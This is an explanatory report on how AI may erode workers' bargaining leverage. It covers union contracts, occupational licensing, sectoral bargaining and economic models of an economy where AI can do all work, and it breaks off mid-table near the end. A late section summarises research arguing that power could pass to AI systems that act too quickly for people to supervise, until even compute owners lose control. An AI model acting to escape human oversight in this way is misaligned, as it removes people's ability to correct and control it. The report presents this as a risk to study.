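Two unions in the United States won written limits on technology. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts, struck for three days in October 2024. Its members went back to work after employers agreed to a large raise, and the two sides left automation for later. They reached an agreement on automation in January 2025, a week before a second strike could have begun. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, won its limits after striking for 148 days in 2023.

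| Group | Stoppage | Main gain in pay | Limit on technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung chip workers, 2026 | 18-day strike called, then averted | 12% of chip profits for ten years, if profits stay high | None in the reported terms |
| Hyundai workers, 2026 | 60 hours over six weeks | Higher base pay and a bonus | Information and talks |
| East and Gulf Coast dockworkers, 2024–25 | 3 days | About 62% over six years | No full automation; partly automated equipment only with staffing guarantees |
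| Screenwriters, 2023 | 148 days | Higher minimum pay and new streaming payments | Studios cannot require writers to use AI or treat its output as a writer's work |

The dockworkers' 3-day strike and the writers' 148-day strike fit the formula for the cost of a stoppage. A port cannot unload ships in advance, and few other ports have room for all the diverted cargo. Studios had finished programmes to release and old ones to keep selling, so the writers had to wait for those stocks to run down. Donald Trump, then president-elect, also publicly backed the dockworkers' position on automation in December 2024, and it is hard to say how much they would have won without his support.

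The dock contract restricts the machines, so employers still need people at the terminal, while the writers' contract mostly protects pay and credit. A studio that gives a writer an AI-produced script must say that AI produced it, and cannot pay the writer less because of it. A writer may use AI with the studio's consent. But the contract doesn't stop studios from developing AI tools, and the two sides left open whether studios may train AI on writers' work.

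Neither limit is permanent. The dock contract runs until September 2030. The writers' contract expired on 1 May 2026, so the guild had to renegotiate its AI terms after three years in which AI had become much better at writing.

### A share of profits or a veto

Workers who use their leverage to win a share of profits gain income but leave the employer free to automate. A veto over machines may not raise this year's pay, but it keeps the employer dependent on the workers and so protects their leverage in later talks. It also gives them some control over how the company deploys AI, though only in workplaces the contract covers. Workers can trade one for the other, as Pacific coast dockworkers did in 1960 when they accepted new machinery in return for a share of the benefits.

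Employers have reasons to prefer paying workers a share of profits to giving them a veto over new machines. Negotiators can settle on a percentage between two offers, and a profit share costs little in a bad year. A veto can cost more each year as machines improve, and it may leave a company behind rivals without one. Staffing guarantees like those on the docks are a compromise, because the employer can use some new equipment but saves less on labour.

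A profit share can also give workers who feel sure of keeping their jobs a reason to welcome automation. Samsung's bonus pool for 2026 could reach about 40 trillion won, or about 510 million won for each of 78,000 chip workers. If the company automated half of those jobs and its profit stayed the same, each remaining worker would get about 1 billion won under the formula. That gain would come at the expense of less secure colleagues and of people Samsung would otherwise have hired. Samsung would save on wages but not on the bonus pool, so a profit share gives it less reason to cut jobs than an equally expensive pay rise would.

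### How long this leverage can last

Much of what the chip workers won depends on the AI boom. Samsung pays the special bonus only if annual operating profit exceeds 200 trillion won from 2026 to 2028, and 100 trillion from 2029 to 2035. Before 2026 its record was 58.9 trillion, set in 2018, so the scheme would have paid nothing in any earlier year. It could also pay nothing in future years if memory prices fall far enough. Payment in shares adds to the risk, because workers must wait up to two years to sell some of them.

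Workers at SK Hynix resisted that risk in August 2026, when they rejected, by 25 votes, an offer to pay 60% of their bonuses in shares (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix unions reject wage deal over stock-based bonuses*). Three weeks later, 57% of voters accepted an offer of half cash and half shares (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash*). They got more cash without a strike, at a time when each day of production was worth a great deal.

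A slump would also weaken the threat to stop work. A company with falling sales and full warehouses loses little when a plant closes for a few weeks. Samsung workers got no performance bonus in 2024, even though their first strike that year lasted around 25 days, longer than the one they threatened in 2026. The union was also smaller in 2024, so the comparison can't show how much of the later success came from the boom and how much from organisation.

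Employers can also move work out of a union's reach. *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Samsung is building a $1.5 billion plant in Vietnam to test older kinds of memory chip, which should open in November 2027. Construction began before workers approved the deal, and there is no evidence that the dispute prompted the project. But a company with plants in two countries can keep more of its output going when workers in one of them strike. How easily employers can move work depends on the industry. Ports have to be near their customers, and a new chip plant takes years to build, but a carmaker that already has a factory abroad can install its robots there first.

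Strikes make automation more attractive. In the example of the 1,000-worker factory, a machine that saved nothing on wages would still be worth up to 150 million if it kept production going through one strike. Hyundai lost about 400 billion won to 16 hours of strikes in 2025 and at least 1 trillion won in 2026, and these losses strengthen the business case for robots. Arnoud finds that the threat of automation lowers wages more where unions are stronger, which also suggests that organisation doesn't protect workers from that threat.

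However, partial automation can raise the leverage of the workers who remain. If machines replace 900 of the 1,000 workers but cannot run without the other 100, those 100 can still cause the whole loss of 150 million, or 1.5 million each. But 100 workers are easier for managers or contractors to replace at short notice than 1,000. They lose their leverage once the firm can run the machines without them for as long as they can afford to strike.

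## The case for groups protected by law

A law can keep workers necessary by requiring a person to do the work, even when a firm could run its machines without them. On this view, legal rules rather than technology determine who keeps leverage. Some rules reserve particular tasks for licensed workers. Others, such as labour law, affect how well workers in any occupation can bargain.

### How a licence keeps a person necessary

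An occupational licence is a government permit that a person must have to do a job legally, and getting one usually requires proof of competence. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes licensing from certification, which protects only a job title, and registration, which only requires people to tell the state that they are practising. About 20% of US workers hold a licence, twice the share who belong to a union. Licensing laws covered only 5% or 6% of the workforce in 1950.

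States wrote licensing laws to keep out unqualified people, but the laws also exclude machines, which cannot hold a licence. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) observes that the law still requires a licensed doctor to prescribe, a licensed lawyer to appear in court and a licensed engineer to sign off a bridge, even where the judgment involved is no longer scarce.

In the earlier bargaining example, banning a machine worth 50 raised the wage from 45 to 70, provided nobody else could do the work. When the law requires a licence, another licence holder usually can do the work, because the law doesn't require a particular person. If that person would do the job equally well for 40, the wage falls to 40. A licence therefore gives bargaining power to the profession as a whole, and its members benefit only if they are scarce or act together.

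AI can make legally protected workers less scarce. Suppose 100 engineers each prepare and sign one design a day. AI then takes over the preparation, and each engineer can check and sign ten designs a day. If demand stays the same, ten engineers can do all the signing. The whole profession could still stop construction by refusing to sign, but 90 engineers now have no work, and any of them could replace one of the ten.

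The number of jobs a rule protects depends on its wording. US regulations require at least two pilots on every large airliner, so airlines need more pilots when they add flights, no matter how little each pilot does. A rule that requires only a signature doesn't set a minimum number of people for a given amount of work.

Personal liability can slow the loss of jobs. If one design in 10,000 leads to a $5 million claim against the engineer who signed it, each signature has an expected cost of $500. The engineer will want at least that much to sign, or will spend longer checking. But the $500 only compensates the engineer for risk and doesn't indicate bargaining power. The engineer could no longer demand it if the AI company agreed to pay the claims.

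### Recent rules on human involvement

Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, only a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional can decide for a health insurer to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Insurers can still use AI to approve requests, so the law requires people only for refusals. Illinois went further in August 2025 and barred companies from offering therapy through AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists there may use AI for administrative work but not to make therapeutic decisions.

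Aviation regulators have also kept their requirement for two pilots. Aircraft makers had proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other rested, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded in 2025 that it could not yet show this to be as safe as having two at the controls.

In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI system from the start-up Doctronic renews routine prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the system can renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Utah allowed this through a programme that lets officials suspend particular rules for companies testing AI, and did not repeal its medical licensing law. A profession can therefore lose a task while its licence stays in force.

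A driving licence gives even less protection, because it matters only while the law requires a driver. In April 2025, California's motor vehicle department proposed letting companies test heavy trucks with nobody on board, which the state had banned.

### What a licence is worth

*Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) compared surveys from 44 countries. Licensed workers earned 6% to 19% more than comparable unlicensed workers, depending on the method. The share of workers with a licence ranged from about 14% in Denmark to more than 40% in India and South Africa.

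This premium reflects more than leverage. Licensing can raise pay by keeping competitors out, but also by improving the quality of the service, which customers will pay more for. People who obtain licences may also differ from other workers in ways that surveys don't measure. The estimates measure the value of protection from unlicensed people, not from machines. If AI could do a job for almost nothing, the gap between pay with licensing and pay without it could be far larger than 19%.

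The benefits of licensing are uneven. *Analyzing the Effects of Occupational Licensing on Earnings Inequality* (Bae, Kleiner and colleagues, 2025) found that between 1983 and 2019 the US licensing premium fell for women relative to men, and for workers without a college education relative to graduates.

Incumbents also gain more than entrants. *Occupational Licensing and Labor Market Fluidity* (Kleiner and Xu, 2025) finds that licensing makes it harder to enter an occupation, both for people without a job and for people in other jobs, and that licensed workers' wages grow faster. Most licensing laws exempt at least some existing practitioners from new requirements. A profession threatened by AI could therefore protect its current members by raising entry requirements, while younger people lose both junior work and the chance to qualify.

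### Paying for a signature

If AI does the work and a professional only approves it, the professional may keep the licence after losing the skill it was meant to certify, and the client then pays only for a signature. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* notes that licensing law has no way to describe what a credential certifies when the licence holder didn't produce the work.

The same paper suggests several replacements, which would affect leverage differently. One is a credential that makes its holder liable for any AI output they sign, even if they were not at fault. Signers would keep some leverage, provided few people were willing to take the risk. Another would certify people for a particular AI-assisted procedure rather than a whole profession, which would let more people compete for the work. A third would certify the procedure itself, which might leave no individual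 with anything to withhold.

Customers bear much of the cost of these protections. Hartley argues in *How Occupational Licensing Hurts the Poor and Holds Back Growth* that restricting entry raises consumers' prices as well as professionals' wages. If AI can prepare a will for $5 and the law requires a $200 signature, some people will go without one. R Street Institute's *How Occupational Licensing Requirements Affect Access to Middle-Skills Pathways* cites research suggesting that licensing may bring the public little benefit. However, Carollo and colleagues find that states are more likely to license occupations in which mistakes do serious harm. In those jobs, a required human check may be worth its price until AI makes fewer mistakes than the person checking it.

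States can repeal licensing laws but seldom have, according to Carollo and colleagues, who followed more than 250 US occupations from 1870 to 2020. Licensing eventually replaced more than half of the weaker certification and registration laws. This record is encouraging for licensed professions, but it comes from a period when repeal would have let in other people, who also needed to earn a living. Letting in AI could save much more money, which gives customers and AI companies more reason to lobby for repeal.

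People can also avoid the licensed service. Illinois's therapy law exempts self-help materials, and a general chatbot that discusses a user's troubles may fall outside the ban if its maker does not present it as therapy. Marty Manley, a former labour organiser and assistant US labour secretary, writes in an essay for the conservative think tank American Compass that about 70% of travel agents' jobs disappeared over two decades once customers could book trips online. A licence would probably not have saved those jobs, because customers were doing the work themselves.

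Firms can also have work prepared abroad and pay a local licence holder only to approve it. This is easier for tax returns and engineering drawings than for surgery or flying, where the licensed person has to be present. Legal protection is probably strongest where a rule requires a person to be present and customers have no informal substitute.

### Who wins legal protection

Groups generally need some strength before they can win a licensing law. Carollo and colleagues collected the founding dates of state professional associations in nine occupations, including doctors, lawyers, nurses, accountants and estate agents. The probability that a state regulated an occupation rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of the association's founding there. Founding a national association had no such direct effect, presumably because state legislatures make most of these laws. Practitioners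 may sometimes have founded an association because they already expected a licensing law, so the 20-point rise could overstate the association's influence.

Competition also gave workers a reason to seek protection. During the mass migration from Europe in the late 19th and early 20th centuries, states were more likely to regulate an occupation when more immigrants were entering it. After regulation, new arrivals had less effect on the number of immigrants in the occupation. AI increases competition in a similar way, so workers in more occupations are likely to ask for protection.

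Most unlicensed workers who seek protection through new licences may be too late. In the early 20th century, a new kind of occupational regulation took about 35 years on average to spread from its first state to 25 states. After 1950 it took about half as long, which is still slow compared with recent progress in AI. Existing licences are also concentrated in a few fields. Health care and social services employ just over 10% of US workers but around a third of licensed workers, while manufacturing jobs are almost entirely unlicensed. Workers in an unlicensed occupation have a weak case for a new licence if they cannot easily show that their mistakes would endanger the public.

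Organised groups don't always win legal protection. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a trained person in heavy self-driving trucks. The Teamsters, a large union that represents many truck drivers, supported both bills, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them. A group that has never had much economic or political strength will rarely get such a law.

### Employer power and weak wages

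Labour law, unemployment benefits and policies that keep unemployment low can help workers who have no licence. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) argue that these matter more than technology. They blame slow US wage growth since 1979 on the decline of unions, a minimum wage that lost value and long periods of high unemployment. In their view, employers can use new technology to take more of a firm's income only because workers already have little bargaining power.

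Bivens and Zipperer argue that employers get this power partly because changing jobs is inconvenient. It may mean a new commute, different childcare and another health insurance plan. Each of these obstacles is small, but together they let an employer pay workers less than the value of what they produce without losing them immediately. In a fully competitive market, a higher minimum wage should reduce employment, yet many studies find no significant effect. Bivens and Zipperer take this as a sign that employers often have room to pay more.

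They also argue that the history of technology doesn't fit the usual explanation. The data, which the Economic Policy Institute published in their full report, include the following:

- Output per hour grew by 4.1% a year in the business cycle that began in 1948, when unemployment averaged 4.2%. In the cycle that began in 2007, growth was about 1.5% and unemployment averaged 6.4%.
- About 13% of employment shifted between occupations in the 1940s, compared with 6% in the 2000s, when computers were far more common.
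- Graduates earned about 35% more than comparable non-graduates in 1979 and 63% more in 2000. The gap was 67% in both 2010 and 2023, so it barely changed as computers continued to improve.

In the late 1990s, the internet spread and productivity grew quickly, yet most workers got healthy raises. Bivens and Zipperer attribute this to low unemployment, which gave workers other jobs to go to.

These figures are good evidence that past technology did not cause mass unemployment, but weaker evidence about bargaining power. In the San Francisco Fed's model, a threat to automate can hold down pay without changing productivity or the mix of occupations, so technology can be a source of employer power. Bivens and Zipperer were writing in March 2024, when the most optimistic forecasts they cite had AI adding about one percentage point a year to productivity growth. They acknowledge that AI could be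 the exception.

In the earlier bargaining example, a worker produces 100, could earn 40 elsewhere and takes half of the surplus. The table shows how different laws could affect the outcome, assuming that the machine is the firm's only alternative.

| Change in law or policy | Wage if the machine is worth 50 | Wage if the machine is worth 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 40 |
| Stronger unions raise the worker's share of the surplus to three-quarters | 47.5 | 40 |
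| Low unemployment or better benefits raise the worker's outside option to 45 | 47.5 | Firm uses the machine; the worker gets 45 elsewhere |
| The law bans the machine | 70 | 70 |

Stronger bargaining rights help only while there is a surplus to share. A better outside option still helps workers after the surplus is gone, although it may lead to them losing this particular job. By this reasoning, the policies that Bivens and Zipperer recommend would do most for workers whom AI can only partly replace. If AI could do nearly all jobs, workers would also need an outside option other than another employer.

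### Bargaining across a whole industry

Manley argues that American unions have little influence over AI partly because the law lets them bargain, at best, with one company at a time. A company that agrees to keep more staff than its rivals may lose customers to those rivals, so unionised companies are reluctant to negotiate over technology at all. Unions also represent fewer than 6% of private-sector workers, down from a peak of about 35% in 1954.

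Sectoral bargaining, in which one agreement covers a whole industry, removes the rivals' advantage. The elasticity formula from the first section, −(1 − s)σ − sη, gives a sense of how many jobs this could save. Suppose labour is 30% of costs (s = 0.3) and is hard to replace (σ = 0.5). Customers switch easily between companies (η = 5) but are less willing to give up the product altogether (η = 1). A 1% raise then reduces employment by 1.85% if one company pays it, and by 0.65% if the whole industry does. If AI makes labour easy to replace (σ = 3), the figures rise to 3.6% and 2.4%. Sectoral bargaining still helps, but with an agreement on wages alone, most of the job losses would remain. The agreement would also have to limit how employers use the machines, as the dockworkers' contract does.

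Several American proposals from late 2026 would strengthen workers' legal rights to bargain. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* asks Congress to let states set up bargaining over AI with several employers at once, which federal labour law currently prevents. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that without this kind of bargaining, high union membership is sometimes not enough to protect workers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* recommends the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier to form unions.

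Manley prefers to start with measures that don't require rewriting labour law from scratch, such as wage boards, where workers, employers and the state set standards for an industry. Elected works councils could discuss new technology inside each company, and workers could have seats on company boards. Board seats give workers a voice in decisions but not the power to withhold something their employer needs. Studies Manley cites found that board seats in Germany and Scandinavia increased investment but did not raise pay.

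Most workers lack the political strength to win any of these changes. In *Building Toward Sectoral Bargaining*, the former union lawyer Rhinehart (2026) points out that Republicans have repeatedly blocked federal bills to strengthen unions. The In These Times article *There's Never Been a Better Time to Pass the PRO Act* urges the incoming Democratic majority in Congress to try again, but President Trump could veto the bill.

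Evidence from Europe, where industry-wide agreements are more common, only modestly supports this case. Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* reports a survey of service-sector unions in 32 countries, published in December 2024. Only 20% had an agreement that addressed AI and 42% were in some form of talks about it, although many of the unions surveyed already had the legal means to bargain over AI.

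A ruling in the Canadian province of Ontario illustrates how little a legal procedure may deliver. The Ontario Public Service Employees Union asked for notice, a much weaker protection than a veto, whenever hospitals expected to use AI. The request covered 14,000 health workers at 57 hospitals. An arbitration board refused it on 17 August 2026, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). The board reasoned that the existing clause on technological change was already broad enough to cover AI. The workers may therefore already have some of the protection they wanted, and the ruling is weak evidence of how strongly employers will resist tougher demands.

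Ontario law bars hospital workers from striking, so it sends these disputes to arbitration. The Ontario Nurses' Association, responding to an award for its members, said arbitration cannot be fair without the right to take industrial action. A hospital cannot easily function without its nurses, which is why a strike would give them great leverage and also why the law denies them that leverage.

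## The case that all workers lose leverage to owners of computing power

A ban on nurses' strikes matters only because hospitals need nurses. If AI and robots could do everything a nurse does, a strike would do a hospital little harm, whether or not the law allowed it. On this view, workers in every occupation eventually lose their leverage in this way. Employers would then depend on whoever owns the chips, data centres and energy that run AI.

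Economists have modelled one part of this argument, that most income would go to the owners of compute. The claim that this income would also give them political power has much weaker support.

### An economy where AI can do all work

*We Won't be Missed*, by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), assumes that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning that a finite amount of compute is enough to do any kind of work. AGI in this sense makes it possible to replace every worker, but not always worthwhile, because the compute needed for some tasks may be worth more than the work itself.

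The definition includes physical work, assuming computers can control the necessary machines, and work that seems to need a human touch. Restrepo argues that enough compute could make up for the lack of that touch, since few parents would turn down a far better doctor for their sick child just because the doctor was an AI.

The model divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing unless it does more bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, moving goods and doing science. If the amount of bottleneck work stayed fixed, its price would rise without limit. People also value supplementary work, but the economy can grow without more of it. Restrepo's examples include crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges. Which work falls into each type depends on what people want in future.

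Machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, so only supplementary work can stay entirely human. Suppose people did all the farming and AI did everything else. As compute grew, AI would produce more of everything else while the food supply stayed the same. Food would eventually become so expensive that it would be profitable to move some compute into farming. People could keep farming, but machines would be doing the same work.

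This result is compatible with the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Under this principle, two trading partners both gain when each does more of what it is relatively good at, even if one is better at everything. That doesn't guarantee that AI will leave some essential work to people, because the principle doesn't require both partners to specialise. A very large partner can end up producing every kind of good, since the small one can't supply enough of any of them.

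### The ceiling on wages

Once AI can do a worker's job, an employer can rent compute instead of hiring. This limits what the worker can earn:

highest wage = price of compute × compute needed to replicate the worker's skill

The compute needed is that for the worker's most computationally demanding task, because that is where a person saves the most compute.

Suppose an hour on an AI chip costs $2, and AI needs 15 chip-hours to do what a power-grid engineer does in an hour. Then no employer will pay the engineer more than $30 an hour. Keeping the grid running is bottleneck work, so in the long run the engineer earns exactly $30.

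Suppose AI would need 40 chip-hours to replace an hour of stage acting, which is supplementary work. That compute costs $80, so actors can earn at most $80 an hour. But if there are so many actors that an extra hour of acting is worth only $25 to audiences, actors earn $25. Theatres keep them because they cost less than the compute that could replace them.

Better AI doesn't necessarily lower the ceiling. If AI became twice as efficient at every task, it would need only 7.5 chip-hours to do an hour of the engineer's work, but each chip-hour would produce twice as much and so cost $4, leaving the ceiling at $30. The engineer loses if AI improves faster at grid work than at other work. If an hour of grid work took only 5 chip-hours and a chip-hour still cost $2, the ceiling would drop to $10.

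### Why labour's share shrinks

In the O-ring model, a worker's effort multiplies the value of what machines do. In Restrepo's long run, that effort only adds to the value machines produce, so an hour of the engineer's time is worth the same as 15 chip-hours. The number of people is limited while compute keeps growing, so people contribute a shrinking share of total output. The table assumes that all work is bottleneck work, that the whole workforce can do the same amount of work as 100 units of compute, and that each unit produces output worth 2.

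| Units of compute | Output | Total wages | Labour share | Output lost if half the workforce stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 200 | 50% | 25% |
| 900 | 2,000 | 200 | 10% | 5% |
| 9,900 | 20,000 | 200 | 1% | 0.5% |

Wages stay the same in this example, but a strike by half the workforce would do less and less damage. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, whereas in the AGI economy "we would not be missed".

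The labour share may take a long time to approach zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second, and that the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ in 2023. To match eight billion brains, compute would have to grow to about 80,000 times its 2023 level on the lowest estimate and 8 million times on the highest, or between 16 and 23 doublings. Fewer doublings would be enough if AI could do people's jobs with less compute than their brains use.

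Average wages can end up higher than before AI. To show this, Restrepo imagines a small group of workers moving to a zone without AI, where they would produce and earn as much as people did before AI. A competitive economy already uses its workers as productively as possible, so the move can't raise total output. The group must therefore have been earning at least that much in the economy with AI.

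This argument assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in the zone would also need land and energy, and data centres could bid up the price of both. The zone gives workers as a group an outside option, which they lose if they can't afford the land. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of such resources. Even if it didn't, total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. But workers who own no land could be worse off.

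The result is also about total wages, so some occupations can lose. It compares the AGI economy with one that has no computers at all. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion*, a published response to the paper, that today's economy is already partly automated and that moving from there to full automation might not benefit workers.

Even without AGI, wages can rise while the labour share falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation in the United States would have both effects, though inequality could still grow.

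Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does scientific research. Better technology then makes each unit of compute more valuable, which raises the wage ceiling. For example, if doubling compute also doubled the level of technology, output would roughly quadruple and wages would double. Workers would keep getting richer, but their share of income would still shrink towards zero.

### Two routes to the same end

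The price of compute may hold automation back even when AI can already do the work. Suppose the grid engineer earns $60 an hour, and AI needs 15 chip-hours to do an hour of the engineer's work. At $8 a chip-hour, replacing the engineer would cost $120 an hour. As compute becomes more plentiful, its price falls. At $4 a chip-hour, the replacement costs $60 and firms start to automate the job. The engineer's wage then falls with the price of compute, reaching $30 when a chip-hour costs $2. No wage drops suddenly, and total wages across the economy rise throughout.

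If algorithms limit automation, compute is plentiful but nobody yet knows how to automate some tasks. The engineer might earn $120 an hour because the skill is scarce and other parts of the economy depend on it. When researchers find a way to automate the engineer's last task, firms adopt it immediately and the wage drops to $30. Total wages can also fall when this happens.

Workers whose skills are automated last would have considerable leverage until AI can do their work, as the case for tasks AI cannot yet do suggests. They might have little warning before they lose it, because the loss depends on a research result rather than a gradual fall in prices. Restrepo expects that the actual path could combine research results with gradually falling prices.

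How long either route takes is uncertain. Thompson and colleagues argue that the change could be slow, partly because yearly gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. They also cite an estimate that, for many tasks, people would remain cheaper than computer vision for decades, even if its cost halved every year.

Some of their evidence is out of date. They noted that the best AI scored 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, while people averaged 62%. AI has since improved a great deal, and the cost of a given level of performance has kept falling. Test scores don't measure the cost of doing a whole job, but the case for a slow transition is weaker than it was in 2025.

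### Wages without bargaining

Like the task model, Restrepo's model has competitive markets and no bargaining, so workers and owners of compute earn what they add to output. The engineer paid $30 has a job and an income but no bargaining power, because the employer can rent 15 chip-hours for the same $30 if the engineer threatens to quit.

Actors could have some leverage. If they organised and refused to work for $25, theatres might pay more, but never more than the $80 it would cost to replace them, so a union could win a raise of at most $55. Strikes might also do less damage than they do now. Automating a factory takes years, but if AI could already do the strikers' work, their employer might only need to rent more compute.

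Actors and other supplementary workers could keep their jobs indefinitely. Fortune (2026) reported that the paper argues most human work won't be automated, but Restrepo only calls it possible that much of today's work "may never be automated". These workers would have little to bargain with, because they would keep their jobs only as long as replacing them isn't worth the compute.

Owners of compute have no leverage in the model either. They receive most of the income, but an owner who charged $3 for a chip-hour would lose customers to others who charged $2. Owners gain bargaining power only if they are few enough, or organised enough, to withhold compute together. The model also doesn't specify who the owners are, and Restrepo suggests that a country could treat compute as a public resource and share the returns among its citizens.

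### Work that only a person can do

Thompson and colleagues object that no amount of compute could replace some people. Sports fans, for instance, care about human struggle and achievement, so a machine that played better wouldn't be a substitute for an athlete. But Thompson and colleagues accept that this may not change the main result, since the economy could still grow without limit as long as AI could do enough other tasks.

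Their objection to constant returns may matter more for workers. The model assumes that doubling both compute and labour doubles output and what people get from it. If rare minerals limited production, extra compute would add less and less to output. The price of compute would then fall, and so would the ceiling on wages.

Consumers' tastes, however, could protect some workers' leverage. As people become richer, they spend more of their income on services such as health care, education and entertainment. If they wanted humans to provide these services and AI could not substitute for those workers, pay in those jobs could keep rising with national income. Athletes, carers and performers might then keep their leverage longer than engineers. This would require some human work to be irreplaceable, but Restrepo assumes that none is.

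Thompson and colleagues also doubt that workers would keep earning what they add to output. If owners of AI became rich enough to dominate politics, they could change how the economy distributes income, and wages could then be well below the ceiling.

### Whether comparative advantage keeps people employed

*Organizing Intelligence*, by Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) of Google DeepMind, examines what happens when firms can combine people and AI. It distinguishes skill at particular tasks from coordination, the ability to work well with others. Unlike people, AIs can be copied as often as a firm likes for the cost of the compute.

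In one example, the workforce is six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders and writers are poor at each other's work, so a mixed team does far better than either group alone. Such teams can compete with an AI that is better than the average person. Running one copy of the AI costs 1, and a person without a job gets 0.25.

| AI's abilities | Wage of coders and writers | Wage of coordinators |
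|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| AI matches the average person | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| AI beats everyone at coding and writing, but coordinates no better than before | 0.39 | 0.48 |

All 14 people keep their jobs throughout, but the coder's rent, the gap between the coder's wage and what the coder would get without a job, shrinks from 3.90 to 0.14.

If AI also becomes much better at coordinating, one giant AI firm supplies the larger of two markets. The coordinators lose their jobs, while coders and writers still find work in the smaller market because of comparative advantage. AI is better than they are at everything, but they are cheap enough for firms to hire. Imas and colleagues stress that this applies only around the threshold of superintelligence, and they do not consider employment if AI improves further.

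Comparative advantage means that people can always produce something of value, but they may not be able to live on what it pays. In a simplified version of the model without coordination, people stop working when:

best productivity relative to AI ≤ income without a job ÷ cost of running AI

Suppose a person is half as productive as AI at their best task, and AI costs $10 an hour to run. No employer will pay the person more than $5 an hour. Someone who needs at least $6 for work to be worthwhile will not take the job. Restrepo's model has no such minimum, so people in it work for any wage.

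People can also lose their jobs with little warning. In another version of the example, the income without a job is 1 instead of 0.25. When people and AI work in the same firms, AI gradually replaces the coders and writers as it improves. But when people work in separate firms from AI, all 12 earn more than they would without a job until firms run only by AI become cheaper, and then they all lose their jobs at once.

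AI probably isn't close to running giant firms. Estimates cited by Imas and colleagues imply that doubling the number of AI agents working together raises output by only 40% to 60%, not counting the value of finishing sooner. If AI learned to coordinate much better, workers could lose their leverage quickly even if AI's skill at individual tasks hardly changed.

### The intelligence curse

Some writers argue that workers would lose political power along with their economic value. In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) describe labour as most people's main source of power. They point out that talent is currently hard to buy because it is scarce, investors can't easily recognise it, and talented people often care about things other than pay. This gives talented people leverage over the rich. But Drago and Laine argue that if an AI were as good as the best researcher,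 anyone with enough chips could run many copies of it, and people who already had capital would keep their advantage permanently.

Drago and Laine expect large office-based companies to replace their staff from the bottom up, which they call pyramid replacement:

1. Companies hire fewer entry-level employees, because AI can do the simplest work.
2. They stop entry-level hiring and cut back on other junior staff.
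3. Layoffs remove the remaining junior staff and begin to reach managers, perhaps during a recession.
4. AI does almost every job in the company.
5. Only the top executives remain, directing AI systems.
6. Some boards replace the executives too.

The essays acknowledge that regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow this down. Drago and Laine call the last step their most speculative, and think human chief executives might keep an advantage for years. The later steps are forecasts, but there is some evidence for the first. Imas and colleagues cite studies in which junior employment in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 8% to 19% through reduced hiring, while senior employment held steady or grew.

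Workers have less leverage when hiring freezes come before layoffs. Entrants have no job to walk out of, so they can't strike against a freeze. Senior workers could strike, but they lose little at first. By the time layoffs reach them, they have fewer colleagues to strike with.

The "curse" concerns governments and companies. Drago and Laine argue that these institutions look after ordinary people because those people either bring in money or can threaten those in power. Governments build schools, for example, because educated workers pay more tax. If most revenue came from AI companies, governments would have less reason to invest in people. Corporate taxes made up only 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, and a large rise in that share would be a sign that the curse had begun.

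Drago and Laine draw a comparison with countries that depend on oil revenue, but recognise that Norway and Oman have used their oil wealth to benefit their citizens. They don't think the curse is inevitable, and to avoid it they propose stronger democratic institutions and AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument about the economy, culture and the state. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence simply because the systems can't work without them. According to the paper, this second kind of influence is more important, and it is easier to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

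Competition would push people out even if no AI system sought power. A company that kept people in charge would lose business to faster rivals, and a government that did so might fall behind other countries. Unions would lose leverage because employers could replace workers with AI. Governments would need fewer taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and would therefore lose less by ignoring them.

The result could be relative or absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people remain well off but control a shrinking share of the economy, much as in Restrepo's model. In the absolute case, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. Which one happens depends partly on whether these resources remain scarce. Restrepo's result about average wages depends on the same condition.

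Government payments might protect people's incomes but not their leverage. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state would then have economic leverage over its citizens. AI companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would help them become richer.

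The two political arguments differ on who would end up in control. Drago and Laine expect it to be people with capital, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power could pass to AI systems, because these systems would make too many decisions too quickly for anyone to supervise. Even the people who own the compute might then lose control of it.

Several steps in the political case are assumptions or forecasts:

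| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| AI can do nearly all paid work | Assumed |
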